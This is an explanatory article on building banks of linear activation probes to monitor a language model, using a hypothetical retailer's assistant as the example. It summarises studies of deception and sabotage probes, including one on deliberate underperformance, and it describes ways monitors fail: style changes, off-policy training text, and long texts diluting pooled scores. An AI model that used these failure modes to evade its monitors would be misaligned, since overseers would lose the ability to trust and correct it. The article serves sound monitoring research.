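# Detecting learned features in neural network activations with banks of tuned probes

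## What a bank of tuned probes is

A bank of tuned probes is a set of small detectors that read the numbers inside a neural network while it runs. Each detector responds to one property, such as a topic in the text, an action the model is taking, or perhaps the intention behind that action. The detectors all receive the same numbers and don't change the network. Each returns a score, which counts as an alarm once it reaches a chosen level. The main use at present is monitoring language models. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), for instance, prototypes the steps for creating a broad set of such probes, with one reusable collection of examples per concept, and tracks how the concepts strengthen and weaken as more words enter the input.

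The running example is a hypothetical retailer whose customer-service assistant is built on a language model. Fifty probes read the model's internal numbers as it writes replies. One probe should respond when the assistant "asks for payment details", another when it "gives medical advice", and another when it "promises a refund". A request for a card number is proper at checkout but alarming almost anywhere else, and a retailer that sells vitamins would want to know if its assistant had started recommending doses. The other 47 probes cover other topics and actions that the retailer has reason to track.

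### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. One can think of an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, which means thousands of dimensions in a large model.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the activations represent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. A strict definition is harder to give. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three and did not fully commit to any. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong.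 If only properties that humans can understand count, the definition excludes any that a protein-folding network may have learned but chemists have not discovered. They leaned towards a third, slightly circular definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single entry of the activation). In practice, someone who builds a bank of trained probes works with understandable properties, because they have to name the property each probe detects before anyone can collect examples of it.

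Most of the field then assumes that each feature has a direction, a fixed arrow of length one in activation space, and that the activation is roughly a weighted sum of these arrows:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation, w₁ is the direction of the first feature, and f₁ is how strongly that feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. One argument Elhage and colleagues give for it is that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if it is stored along a direction, but not if it is stored in a more complicated way. The hypothesis is unproven, and some features appear to violate it.

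### Three probes on one activation

A linear probe applies the hypothesis directly by representing a feature as a direction. It multiplies the activation by that direction entry by entry and adds the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when the activation points the same way as the probe.

Suppose the assistant has just written "card number" and its activation is (1.7, 0.2, −1.1, −0.1), with four entries instead of thousands. Every probe raises an alarm at a score of 1.5 or more.

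| Probe | Direction | Products | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks for payment details | (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0) | 1.36 + 0 + 0.66 + 0 | 2.02 | yes |
| gives medical advice | (0, 0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0 + 0.12 + 0 + 0.08 | 0.20 | no |
| promises a refund | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.02 + 0.16 + 0 + 0 | 1.18 | no |

The refund score is oddly high for a reply that promises no refund. Shi and colleagues split any such score into signal, cross-talk and a residual. The activation above contains the payment feature at strength 2, plus small leftovers of (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1). The payment and refund directions are not perpendicular (their dot product is 0.48), so the payment feature adds 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 to the refund score as cross-talk. The leftovers add the other 0.22, which is the residual. With the payment feature at strength 3, the refund score would reach 1.66 and the probe would raise a false alarm,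 although nothing about refunds had changed.

### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but networks seem to represent more than n features. They can do this by letting the features' directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

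Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition by training small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Rare features can overlap with little harm because they seldom occur together. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

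Small cases show how overlap affects a detector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates overlap with three colours in two dimensions, and Shi and colleagues use a similar arrangement of three directions at 120° to one another. If one feature is present at strength 1, its own detector scores 1 and the other two score −½, so any threshold between 0 and 1 gives perfect detection. If all three features are present equally, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no detector can distinguish "all three" from "none".

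Two features in one dimension behave much the same way. If one pushes the single number up by 1 and the other pushes it down by 1, Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout captures at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout that cuts off negative values becomes nearly perfect as the features grow rarer. They conclude that a feature may be present even if its linear score is poor. This limit matters less for a bank because a threshold is also a cut-off, so an alarm at +0.5 catches the first feature except when both occur together.

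### The matched filter

The idea of a bank comes from signal processing. A radar set sends out a pulse of known shape and records the echo along with noise. A matched filter finds the echo by sliding a copy of the pulse, called a template, along the recording. At each position, the filter multiplies the template and the recording sample by sample and adds up the products. The sum peaks where the recording contains the template's pattern.

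*Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified* (Stanković and Mandic, 2021) gives an example with two short patterns and a filter tuned to each. Each filter's output peaks at the right position when the input contains its own pattern, but the filter fails to detect the other pattern. To search for K patterns, one runs K filters side by side and selects the pattern with the largest output, or any pattern whose output exceeds a threshold. The filters' templates must have equal energy for the outputs to be comparable, because a higher-energy template would score higher on everything. This is one reason to give probe directions length one.

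A linear probe performs the same operation as a matched filter, but its template moves from token to token rather than sliding within an activation, because the entries of an activation have fixed positions. Matched filtering is also related to neural networks themselves. *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (2021) observes that the matched filtering rule is equivalent to a feedforward network. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) rewrite the output of a large class of deep networks as a bank of matched filters, with one template per class plus a constant, though these templates, unusually, depend on the input.

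A classical result shows that such a bank is the optimal classifier for fixed, known signals in white Gaussian noise, which is random noise that is equally strong in every direction. Activations do not meet that condition. For the payment probe, the noise is largely the other features in the text, and these lie along particular directions, some of them close to the probe's own. A plain copy of the feature's direction is therefore not in general the best linear detector, because the best one must account for how everything else varies.

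### From thermometers to concept vectors

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of each layer of an image network, without altering the network, and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block they list. The error also fell, from 8% to 2%, in a digit-recognition network with untrained weights, so a property can be readable from activations even if training didn't put it there.

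In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) asked whether single neurons were already detectors. They compared each unit of several vision networks with 1,197 visual concepts. They set each unit's threshold so that its activation exceeded it at only 0.5% of image positions, and counted the unit as a detector if the area it marked overlapped the labelled area of a concept by more than 4% (shared area divided by combined area). When they randomly rotated the activations of one layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector dropped by 80%, although the rotated layer supported exactly the same classifications. The individual neurons in that layer therefore matched more concepts than random directions did. A bank that reads directions has the advantage of not needing neurons with one clean meaning, which seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage and colleagues remark.

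*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, the method closest to a modern trained probe, and a test built on them, TCAV. Users define a concept such as "striped" by supplying examples, in some experiments only 30 pictures from a search engine. A linear classifier separates the activations for these examples from those for random pictures, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's direction. Because a random set of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose results were consistent.

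### Two ways to tune a detector

A trained probe is tuned using labelled examples. For "asks for payment details", the retailer collects replies that do so and replies that do not, runs both sets through the frozen model, and records the activations. It then fits a classifier, adjusting the direction and the threshold to separate the two sets as well as possible. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) identifies two choices in this procedure. The first is how to turn labelled activations into a direction. Logistic regression is a common method. Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's is simpler, but it misses any property that doesn't change the average. The second choice is how to reduce the many activations of a sentence to one, which is called pooling. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) scores every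 token with the same dot product and takes the mean.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, gets its tuning without labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. In the notation of Shi and colleagues it computes

z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is the activation strength of one unit, called a latent. A row of U and its entry in b work much like a probe and its threshold. The SAE takes a dot product with the row, shifts the result by the entry in b, and applies the function σ, which in the simplest design sets negative results to zero. The matching column of D is the latent's direction, the vector it contributes when the SAE reconstructs the activation as ĥ. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most entries of z at zero. Training uses no labels for what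 the latents should detect. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the texts on which a latent is active and writes a label for it.

Early large dictionaries had 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. About 12 million of the Claude latents were ever active. Shi and colleagues caution against treating these figures as counts of the models' features, because the designer chooses the number of latents and many of them probably overlap.

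A trained probe is aimed at the right target, but it also picks up accidental patterns in its examples. A latent avoids this problem because it isn't trained on those examples, but it may detect something other than what the retailer wanted, such as requests for card numbers but not for bank details.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the retailer's staff read 1,050 replies, mark the 50 that ask for payment details, and sort all 1,050 by the payment probe's score.

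| Score | Asks for payment details | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 or more | 30 | 10 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 10 | 40 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 6 | 150 |
| below 1.0 | 4 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at 1.5, the probe flags 40 of the 50 replies that contain the feature, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%. It also flags 50 of the 1,000 replies that do not, a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. At 2.0, the TPR is 60% and the FPR is 1%.

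The AUROC (the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR) summarizes the probe's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random reply with the feature scores above a random reply without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 such pairs. Counting ties within a row as half, the reply with the feature scores higher in 46,400 of them, for an AUROC of 0.93. Despite this good AUROC, 50 of the 90 alarms at the threshold of 1.5 are false, because the feature is so rare that the 5% of replies without it that trigger an alarm outnumber the 80% of replies with it that do.

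### Stability, dimensionality and reliability

Whether the 50 probes are useful to the retailer depends as much on the features as on the fitting, including whether each feature's direction stays the same. If the retailer installs a new version of the model, the direction that carried "asks for payment details" may have moved, but a probe fitted to the old version will still produce scores that look normal. Latents have this problem even when the model doesn't change. Shi and colleagues note that they can vary from one fit to the next, so a labelled latent may have no counterpart when the SAE is trained again.

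A second issue is how many dimensions the feature fills, since a dot product gives only one number. Shi and colleagues describe work that found days, months and years arranged on circles in two-dimensional planes, but they add that correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle, so this interpretation is contested. If the days of the week do lie evenly on a circle, a probe pointed at Monday gives Sunday and Tuesday the same score, and no threshold will separate them. Fits can also look unstable when they are not, because a plane has no preferred pair of axes, and two fits may choose different but equally correct directions within it.

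The last is reliability, which is how closely a detector's response tracks its feature on the replies it meets in use, not only on those used to fit it. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a concept vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example executives wore suits and ties. A payment probe fitted on requests that all mention a card could similarly raise a false alarm whenever a customer buys a greeting card. Even a probe that tracks its feature faithfully may detect a property that the model never uses. Its alarm is then good evidence about the text but much weaker evidence about what the assistant will do next.

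## Defining each feature and collecting examples of it

A trained probe also learns accidental patterns in its examples, so most of the work on a new probe comes before fitting. This work includes defining the feature, deciding how broad it is, gathering positive examples and closely matched negative ones, checking the labels, and splitting the data for testing. Mistakes at any of these steps are easy to miss because test accuracy can stay high despite them.

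### Writing the definition

*What are They Thinking?* calls this work delineation and applies it to four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. The researchers drafted a definition of each concept, then asked a language model for examples with and without the concept, but did not give it the draft. Each researcher labelled the examples independently, using both the draft and intuition. This revealed criteria they were applying but had not written down. They added these, removed others that turned out not to matter, and settled each definition after two or three rounds. They defined ambition, roughly, as a character's desire to reach a goal or a higher status through effort, skill or courage, and envy as resentment of an advantage that the subject wants and someone else seems to have.

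Four people then labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy, marking doubtful ones "borderline". Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for both concepts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers dropped every example whose majority label could have changed if an unsure annotator had chosen the other label, which removed 37 examples for ambition and 29 for envy. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the set is also easier than real text, which includes borderline cases. Keeping those cases as a separate test set seems better than discarding them.

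Disagreement between annotators often means that the definition is too loose. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three concepts, the environmental, social and governance (ESG) topics by which investors judge companies. Three experts labelled each sentence. All three agreed on 90% of the environmental sentences, 92% of the social ones and 87% of the governance ones, and the probes also did worst on governance. The study tested a second detection method too, and some of its most confident errors on governance look like labelling problems, which better fitting can't fix. For example, a sentence describing each director's duty to disclose conflicts of interest is labelled "not governance".

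For the retailer, a workable definition of "asks for payment details" might be: *the reply asks the customer for information that someone could use to take or send money, such as a full card number, a security code or a bank account number.* Asking for an order number or a preferred payment method does not count, nor does linking to the checkout page. Asking for the last four digits of a card is borderline. The definition leaves out whether the customer is at checkout, because that is a fact about the situation, which a different detector can cover.

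### Choosing how broad the feature is

A probe can be less accurate when the definition of its feature is too broad, as with deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of identical factual statements, with instructions to be honest in one half of each pair and deceptive in the other. A probe trained with generic instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The researchers also wrote instruction pairs for sixteen specific types of deception, such as concealment and forgery. The single probe that did best on validation data averaged 0.721, while the best type-specific probe for each dataset averaged 0.797.

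The last figure is inflated because the researchers picked each winner on the same dataset they used to report its result. However, when they picked the winner on one half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On new datasets written for each type, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases, but it ranked among the top three for its own type in only eight.

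A feature defined too broadly produces false alarms. The generic probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company's reputation. Defining features too narrowly leads to misses or to several probes that detect nearly the same thing. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so a bank would gain little from including all six. The retailer could start with narrow definitions and merge any whose probes give nearly identical scores. "Asks for personal information" would be too broad, since the assistant routinely has a legitimate reason to ask for delivery addresses.

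### Positives and hard negatives

Random negatives make the task too easy. If a retailer uses payment requests as positives and chat about shoe sizes as negatives, any probe that responds to money will score well. Hard negatives avoid this problem because they lack the feature but share the vocabulary, style and situation of the positives.

*What are They Thinking?* builds its examples in pairs to stop sentence patterns from revealing the label (label leakage). The researchers took 30,000 templates of one to three sentences from old books. For each template, GPT-4o wrote two new passages with the same order of subjects and verbs, one with the concept and one without. From a line in which a character firmly says she wants the girls to understand something, it wrote a positive example in which Jake aims for a million followers and a negative one in which Sarah needs her followers to see a post.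 The researchers changed the setting every five examples, moving among the workplace, sport, politics and others. They deleted pairs containing obvious words, such as any form of "ambition" or "aspire", and kept only pairs whose two passages received opposite labels. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept. Because each template supplies one example to each class, its grammar can't predict the label if GPT-4o followed it. The researchers checked whether GPT-4o followed the templates only by reading samples.

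At layers 15 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, the probes matched 90% to 96% of the labels for the four concepts. But an ambition probe still reached 87% when the researchers averaged the vectors that represent the separate words, before the model had combined them in any way. They conclude that simple averaging is enough to detect a concept in short texts. The result also suggests that a probe can predict many of the labels from vocabulary alone. The templates equalize the grammar, but a passage about ambition still tends to contain words like "milestone" and "startup".

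These negatives have a second gap, because the instructions for writing them forbade even the opposite of the concept. The positives for ambition could not show a lack of it either, so text about someone who has given up on promotion should appear in neither class. We can't tell from the training how the probe would respond to such text. The opposite matters a great deal for a payment probe, because shops often write that they will never ask for a card number.

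*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) pairs two replies to the same user message so that a probe can't use the topic as a clue. In three of the four test sets for harmful replies, each message has one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that responds only to the topic scores at chance. Examples also need to vary in style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted only on neutrally worded pairs failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding versions in four styles produced probes that also worked on styles absent from the training data.

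The table applies these ideas to the payment probe.

| Situation | Asks for payment details | Hard negative | Shared by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | To finish your order, please type in your card number and expiry date. | To finish your order, please type in your street address and postcode. | a request for information |
| Refund | I can send the refund today if you give me your bank account number. | I can send the refund today to the bank account number we have on file. | "bank account number" |
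| Gift | Which card would you like to use for the flowers? I'll need the long number on the front. | Which card would you like to send with the flowers? I'll need the message for the front. | "card" and a request |
| Failed payment | Your payment did not go through. What is the three-digit code on the back? | Your payment did not go through. We will never ask for the three-digit code on the back. | the security code |

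Each negative example rules out a shortcut the probe could learn. Without the refund pair, for instance, the probe could respond to any mention of a bank account. Next, the retailer would write many more pairs for each situation and vary their style.

### Checking the labels

Because 15,000 examples are too many for people to read carefully, *What are They Thinking?* used GPT-4o again to relabel all of them. On the examples that people had labelled, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time for ambition, 93% for envy, and 92% for investigation and democracy. If the 93% held across the whole envy dataset, about 1,000 of its 15,350 labels would be wrong.

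These figures also limit what we can conclude from the probe accuracies. The democracy probe at layer 15 matched 96% of the labels, although the classifier that assigned them had matched only 92% of the human labels. The examples that people labelled may have been harder than average. The probe may also have learned patterns specific to the model that both wrote and judged the examples. Checkervarty's procedure for harmful replies and instruction-following is stricter, because two language models both had to agree with the intended label and he checked 30–40% of those examples by hand.

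A label can also be accurate but describe something other than the intended feature. Natarajan and colleagues labeled their deception training data by the instructions the model received, and their probes seem to detect an intent to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* similarly finds that one family of probes detects that a model is working under deceptive instructions, whether or not the deception succeeds. If the retailer tells its assistant to request card numbers and labels every resulting reply as positive, it may end up with a probe for the instruction. Someone should label each reply by whether it actually requests a card number.

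### Splitting the data

Suppose the retailer writes 40 payment requests, has a model paraphrase each into ten versions, and puts a random fifth of the 400 versions into the test set. Almost every test item then has a close copy in the training data, so accuracy will be very high but will mostly measure whether the probe recognizes those 40 requests. The retailer can fix this by keeping all versions of each request in the same set. If accuracy then drops sharply, the earlier figure came from the copies.

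Near-identical pairs with opposite labels also belong in the same split, because a probe that has memorized the wording of the positive will tend to misclassify the negative, which can make the probe look worse than it is. Separate sources can also overlap by accident, so Checkervarty searched every generated set for exact and near duplicates of the evaluation data and found none.

Even a clean split between training and test examples can overstate how accurate a probe will be on new data. *What are They Thinking?* drew both sets from the same generator with the same prompts, and the researchers warn that test accuracy may not carry over to unseen data. A harder test holds out every example of one situation, such as refunds, and fits the probe on the others. Using test examples to choose the probe's design can also inflate its measured accuracy. The ESG researchers placed each sentence inside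 a question about the concept, and they chose the probe's wording partly by its accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences that they used to report results. They acknowledge that this makes those results somewhat optimistic.

### How many labels a probe needs

The ESG study measured accuracy on 500 test sentences as the number of training labels grew. The table averages its results over four models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The last column shows the accuracy of always answering "no" on each full dataset.

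| Concept | 100 labels | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 91% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 67% |
| Social | 86% | 88% | 89% | 90% | 60% |
| Governance | 81% | 84% | 85% | 87% | 73% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first hundred labels. With 250 labels, the probes matched or beat the model's own yes-or-no answer about the sentence in 11 of 12 combinations of model and concept. The governance score of 81% is only eight points higher than a probe would get by never raising an alarm. The question around each sentence also helped the probes, because it often stated the concept explicitly. Given only the sentence, which is closer to what a monitor of ordinary replies would read, governance probes trained on 1,000 labels scored about 83% on all three models tested, compared with 86% to 88% with the best wording of the question for each model.

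Checkervarty found that some features need more examples than others. He trained probes on Gemma-3-27B with 10 to 590 generated conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. For each learning curve, he measured the half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The median half-gain size was 22 for the first two concepts and 164 for instruction-following.

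Instruction-following wasn't harder to learn within a single kind of conversation. When the training and test examples came from the same kind, the half-gain size was about 11, against 7 for the other concepts. But instruction-following transferred less well between kinds. For high-stakes situations, training on every kind except the one tested gave 95% of the improvement from the full mixture. For instruction-following it gave two thirds, and only about half when Checkervarty used real conversations.

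The retailer can run a version of this test before writing hundreds of examples, by fitting a probe on checkout requests alone and scoring it on refunds, gifts and failed payments. In Checkervarty's tests of such transfers on real conversations, the average-case AUROCs were 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for instruction-following. If the retailer's score is near the top of that range, more examples of almost any kind will help. If it is near the bottom, each situation needs its own examples, and the probe will probably work poorly in any situation the retailer has forgotten.

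### What the scores track as a text grows

Training examples are usually short, but a monitor has to follow long conversations. *What are They Thinking?* tested probes on longer text, using 50 stories per concept. Each story has three ten-sentence paragraphs joined by two linking sentences, and only the linking sentences contain the concept. The researchers ran the probe on the newest token after every word. Averaged over the stories, the ambition score rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it afterwards. In another text, one part of a sentence implied ambition and another implied investigation, and each probe responded to the part that implied its concept.

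This is encouraging evidence that a probe trained on a few sentences can locate a feature in a longer text. But averaging over 50 stories hides errors in individual stories, so the result doesn't give a false alarm rate. The researchers also chose the layer that showed the pattern best on these same stories.

The ESG study instead tested whether a score indicates how much of a text concerns the concept. The researchers assembled ten-sentence paragraphs in which zero to ten sentences were about the concept, with 30 paragraphs for each number. They computed the rank correlation between the score and that number, which is 1 if the score always rises with it. For probes that read the paragraph's average activation, the correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 across models and concepts. Excluding the paragraphs with zero or ten relevant sentences lowered the range to 0.76 to 0.91. So a probe trained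 only on yes-or-no labels can produce a score that roughly tracks the number of relevant sentences. It is unknown whether the score also tracks how strongly a single sentence expresses the concept, because the ESG datasets have no graded labels.

Averaging had the opposite effect in the stories. A running average of all activations so far removed the rise and fall, since two sentences in 32 barely move an average. An average can estimate how much of a conversation is about payments, but detecting a single request for a card number requires a score that reacts to the latest words.

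### Text that the monitored model did not write

Most of the training examples above are off-policy, meaning that the monitored model didn't write them. A model's activations when it reads "please give me your card number" may differ from its activations when it writes that request. A probe trained on text the model read could therefore miss the request when the model writes it.

The results of Natarajan and colleagues are consistent with this worry. They trained their probes on factual statements inserted as if the model had said them, and tested them on responses the model had written. The generic probe's average AUROC was the 0.689 given above, while probes trained on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But the situations also changed, from plain facts to insider trading and deliberate underperformance, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes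 from authorship.

Checkervarty used four language models to write his training conversations, and the choice of model had little effect on how many examples a probe needed or how well it eventually performed. However, none of the four was the model being probed, so this is little evidence about the benefit of using a model's own text. In some cases, the information given to the generator about the test conversations mattered more. When the generator had only a definition and an example, a probe for instruction-following trained on 590 generated conversations reached an average AUROC of only 0.71.

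The retailer's assistant writes payment requests at every checkout, so the logs will contain plenty of examples for both training and testing. Medical advice should be much rarer, so it makes sense to train that probe on examples written for the purpose and save the few real replies for the test set, to check whether the probe works on the assistant's own words.

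## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the form of each probe

Once the retailer has labelled examples, it has to decide which layer and tokens each probe reads, what kind of classifier scores those tokens, and how to pool the scores.

### Which layer to read

A language model's last layers have to produce the next token, so other properties of the text may be easier to read from earlier layers. Researchers still often read the last layer by default. Probe accuracy did rise with depth in the image classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, but that network was trained on the same classification task that the probes performed.

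Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested this on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and 24 text classification tasks, and also probed inside the layers. Each layer has an attention half, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward half, which processes every token separately. Both halves add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which most probes read. The best place to read was usually 50% to 70% of the way through the model. Moving the probe from the end of the residual stream to 60% depth raised accuracy by only about 0.5 percentage points on average, and lowered it for one model. Reading the rescaled copy of the stream that enters the feedforward half at the same depth raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average, with gains for all nine models.

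Probing at 60% depth requires nothing extra, so it is a sensible place to start. However, Odonnat and colleagues chose that figure after seeing the results, and it did not beat the last layer in 22% of the model-task pairs. These were tasks like sorting news by topic, and a probe for an action or an intention may work best at a different depth.

The retailer should therefore try several layers, but not use the test data to choose between them. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared twelve layers per model, choosing the layer on two thirds of the data and testing it on the rest. Reporting the best layer's test accuracy instead would have inflated the result by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. This inflation is small, but many of the differences between layers are small too.

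A detector can also read several layers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fits a separate linear probe at each of six depths between 30% and 90% of the way through the model and uses them as an ensemble. The drawback is that saved activations take up more storage in proportion to the number of layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses only the layer halfway through the model and recommends saving that layer's activations to disk to make trying new probe designs quick. A bank benefits even more from using one layer, because all fifty of the retailer's probes can share the same saved activations.

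### Which tokens to read

An activation in a language model of this kind reflects its own token and the tokens before it, but not those after it. Only the last token's activation could therefore summarize the whole text, and many probes read only that one. The summary may leave out what the probe is meant to detect. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the earlier context in any one activation as compressed and filtered, and argues that combining many positions recovers information that no single position keeps. If the assistant asks for a card number and then spends three paragraphs on the returns policy, the request may be hard to detect from the activation at the final full stop.

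The choice of tokens also has to match the definition of the feature. The retailer defined "asks for payment details" as something the reply does, so the probe should skip the customer's message. Otherwise a customer who writes "do you need my card number?" could set it off. The activations of the reply still carry information about the message, so the training set also needs negatives in which only the customer mentions a card. Odonnat and colleagues also leave out padding and the markers at the start and end of a text. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of pooling rules, includes a narrower selection that uses only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

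Whichever tokens are selected, a probe should be fitted and used on the same kind. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then used them to score every token and took the highest score. In every comparison, this gave a worse AUROC than scoring only the last token. The result shows that a direction that works at the end of a text can fail in the middle. Because the study never fitted a direction on all the tokens, the result isn't evidence against taking the highest score in general.

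### How to pool the scores

Let sₜ = w·hₜ be a linear probe's score at token t of a text with n tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to turn these scores into one, including:

- last token: sₙ
- mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- maximum: the largest of s₁, …, sₙ
- attention: a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ, where aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / (e^(q·h₁) + … + e^(q·hₙ))

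Attention pooling takes a weighted average over the tokens. A second direction q, fitted together with w, sets each token's weight. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with a higher q·hₜ get more weight.

Suppose a request for a card number takes up ten tokens, each with a score of 3, while every other token scores 0. The alarm threshold is 1.5. For attention pooling, suppose q·hₜ is 5 higher on the ten request tokens than elsewhere, so each gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The last column is for texts without a request, and assumes each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 1.5.

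| Tokens in the text | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Chance that the maximum gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.98 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 0.15 | 2.66 | 3 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.39 | 3 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.004 | 3 | almost 100% |

Averaging the token scores detects the request only if the request fills at least half of the text. Attention pooling easily detects it in 200 tokens but fails at 10,000, because thousands of small weights add up to more than ten large ones. Taking the maximum score never misses the request, but each additional token increases the chance of a false alarm.

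A compromise is to average the scores over a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, the request still scores 3, while a single stray token with a score of 3 raises its window's average to only 0.3. An exponential moving average is similar but gives recent tokens more weight. If each new average is half the new score and half the old average, a stray token with a score of 3 raises the average from 0 to 1.5, enough for an alarm.

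No pooling rule worked best in every comparison on real text. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for the environmental topic and the maximum for the social and governance topics. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention pooling was consistently worse than the mean at predicting the labels of safety classifiers. The paper suggests that q gets little training on which tokens matter when positive examples are rare, although balancing the labels did not close the gap. Its probes read a transformed version of the activations, so the result may not carry over to ordinary ones. By contrast, the Gemini researchers' attention probes reached a median AUROC of 0.975 on twelve public datasets with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. Those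 probes also contained a small neural network, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

Attention pooling may seem too slow for monitoring a reply as the model writes it, since every new token changes all the weights. In fact, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives a simple update:

new average = old average + β × (new score − old average)

Here β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The monitor only needs to store the average and the total weight, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

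### Which linear classifier to fit

Three common methods compute the direction w from labelled activations. In what follows, μ₁ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₀ is the average activation of the negative examples.

The difference of means is w = μ₁ − μ₀, which ignores how much the activations vary around the two averages.

The whitened detector corrects for this variation:

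w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry of the activation varies and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of noisy directions.

Logistic regression finds w and a constant b by minimizing a loss. *Telling FIBS* uses the standard form, the average over the training examples of

log(1 + e^(−ys)), with s = w·h + b

where y is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. (The study also divides h by a typical activation size.) A positive with a score of 3 adds 0.05 to the total before averaging, while one with a score of −3 adds 3.05. Errors and close calls therefore determine most of the fit, and clear cases hardly affect it.

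**Why whitening is optimal for Gaussian classes.** Suppose the activations in both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₀. For any direction w, the scores in each class are then also Gaussian. Their averages differ by w·δ and their variance is wᵀΣw, so the distance between the classes in standard deviations is

d = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

The chosen FPR fixes the number of standard deviations, z, by which the threshold exceeds the average negative score. The TPR is then the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d − z. Since w affects the TPR only through d, the direction with the largest d gives the highest TPR at every FPR.

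To find it, rescale the activation space so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The difference between the means becomes δ′ = Σ^(−½)δ, the probe becomes u = Σ^(½)w, and the formula becomes

d = u·δ′ / |u|

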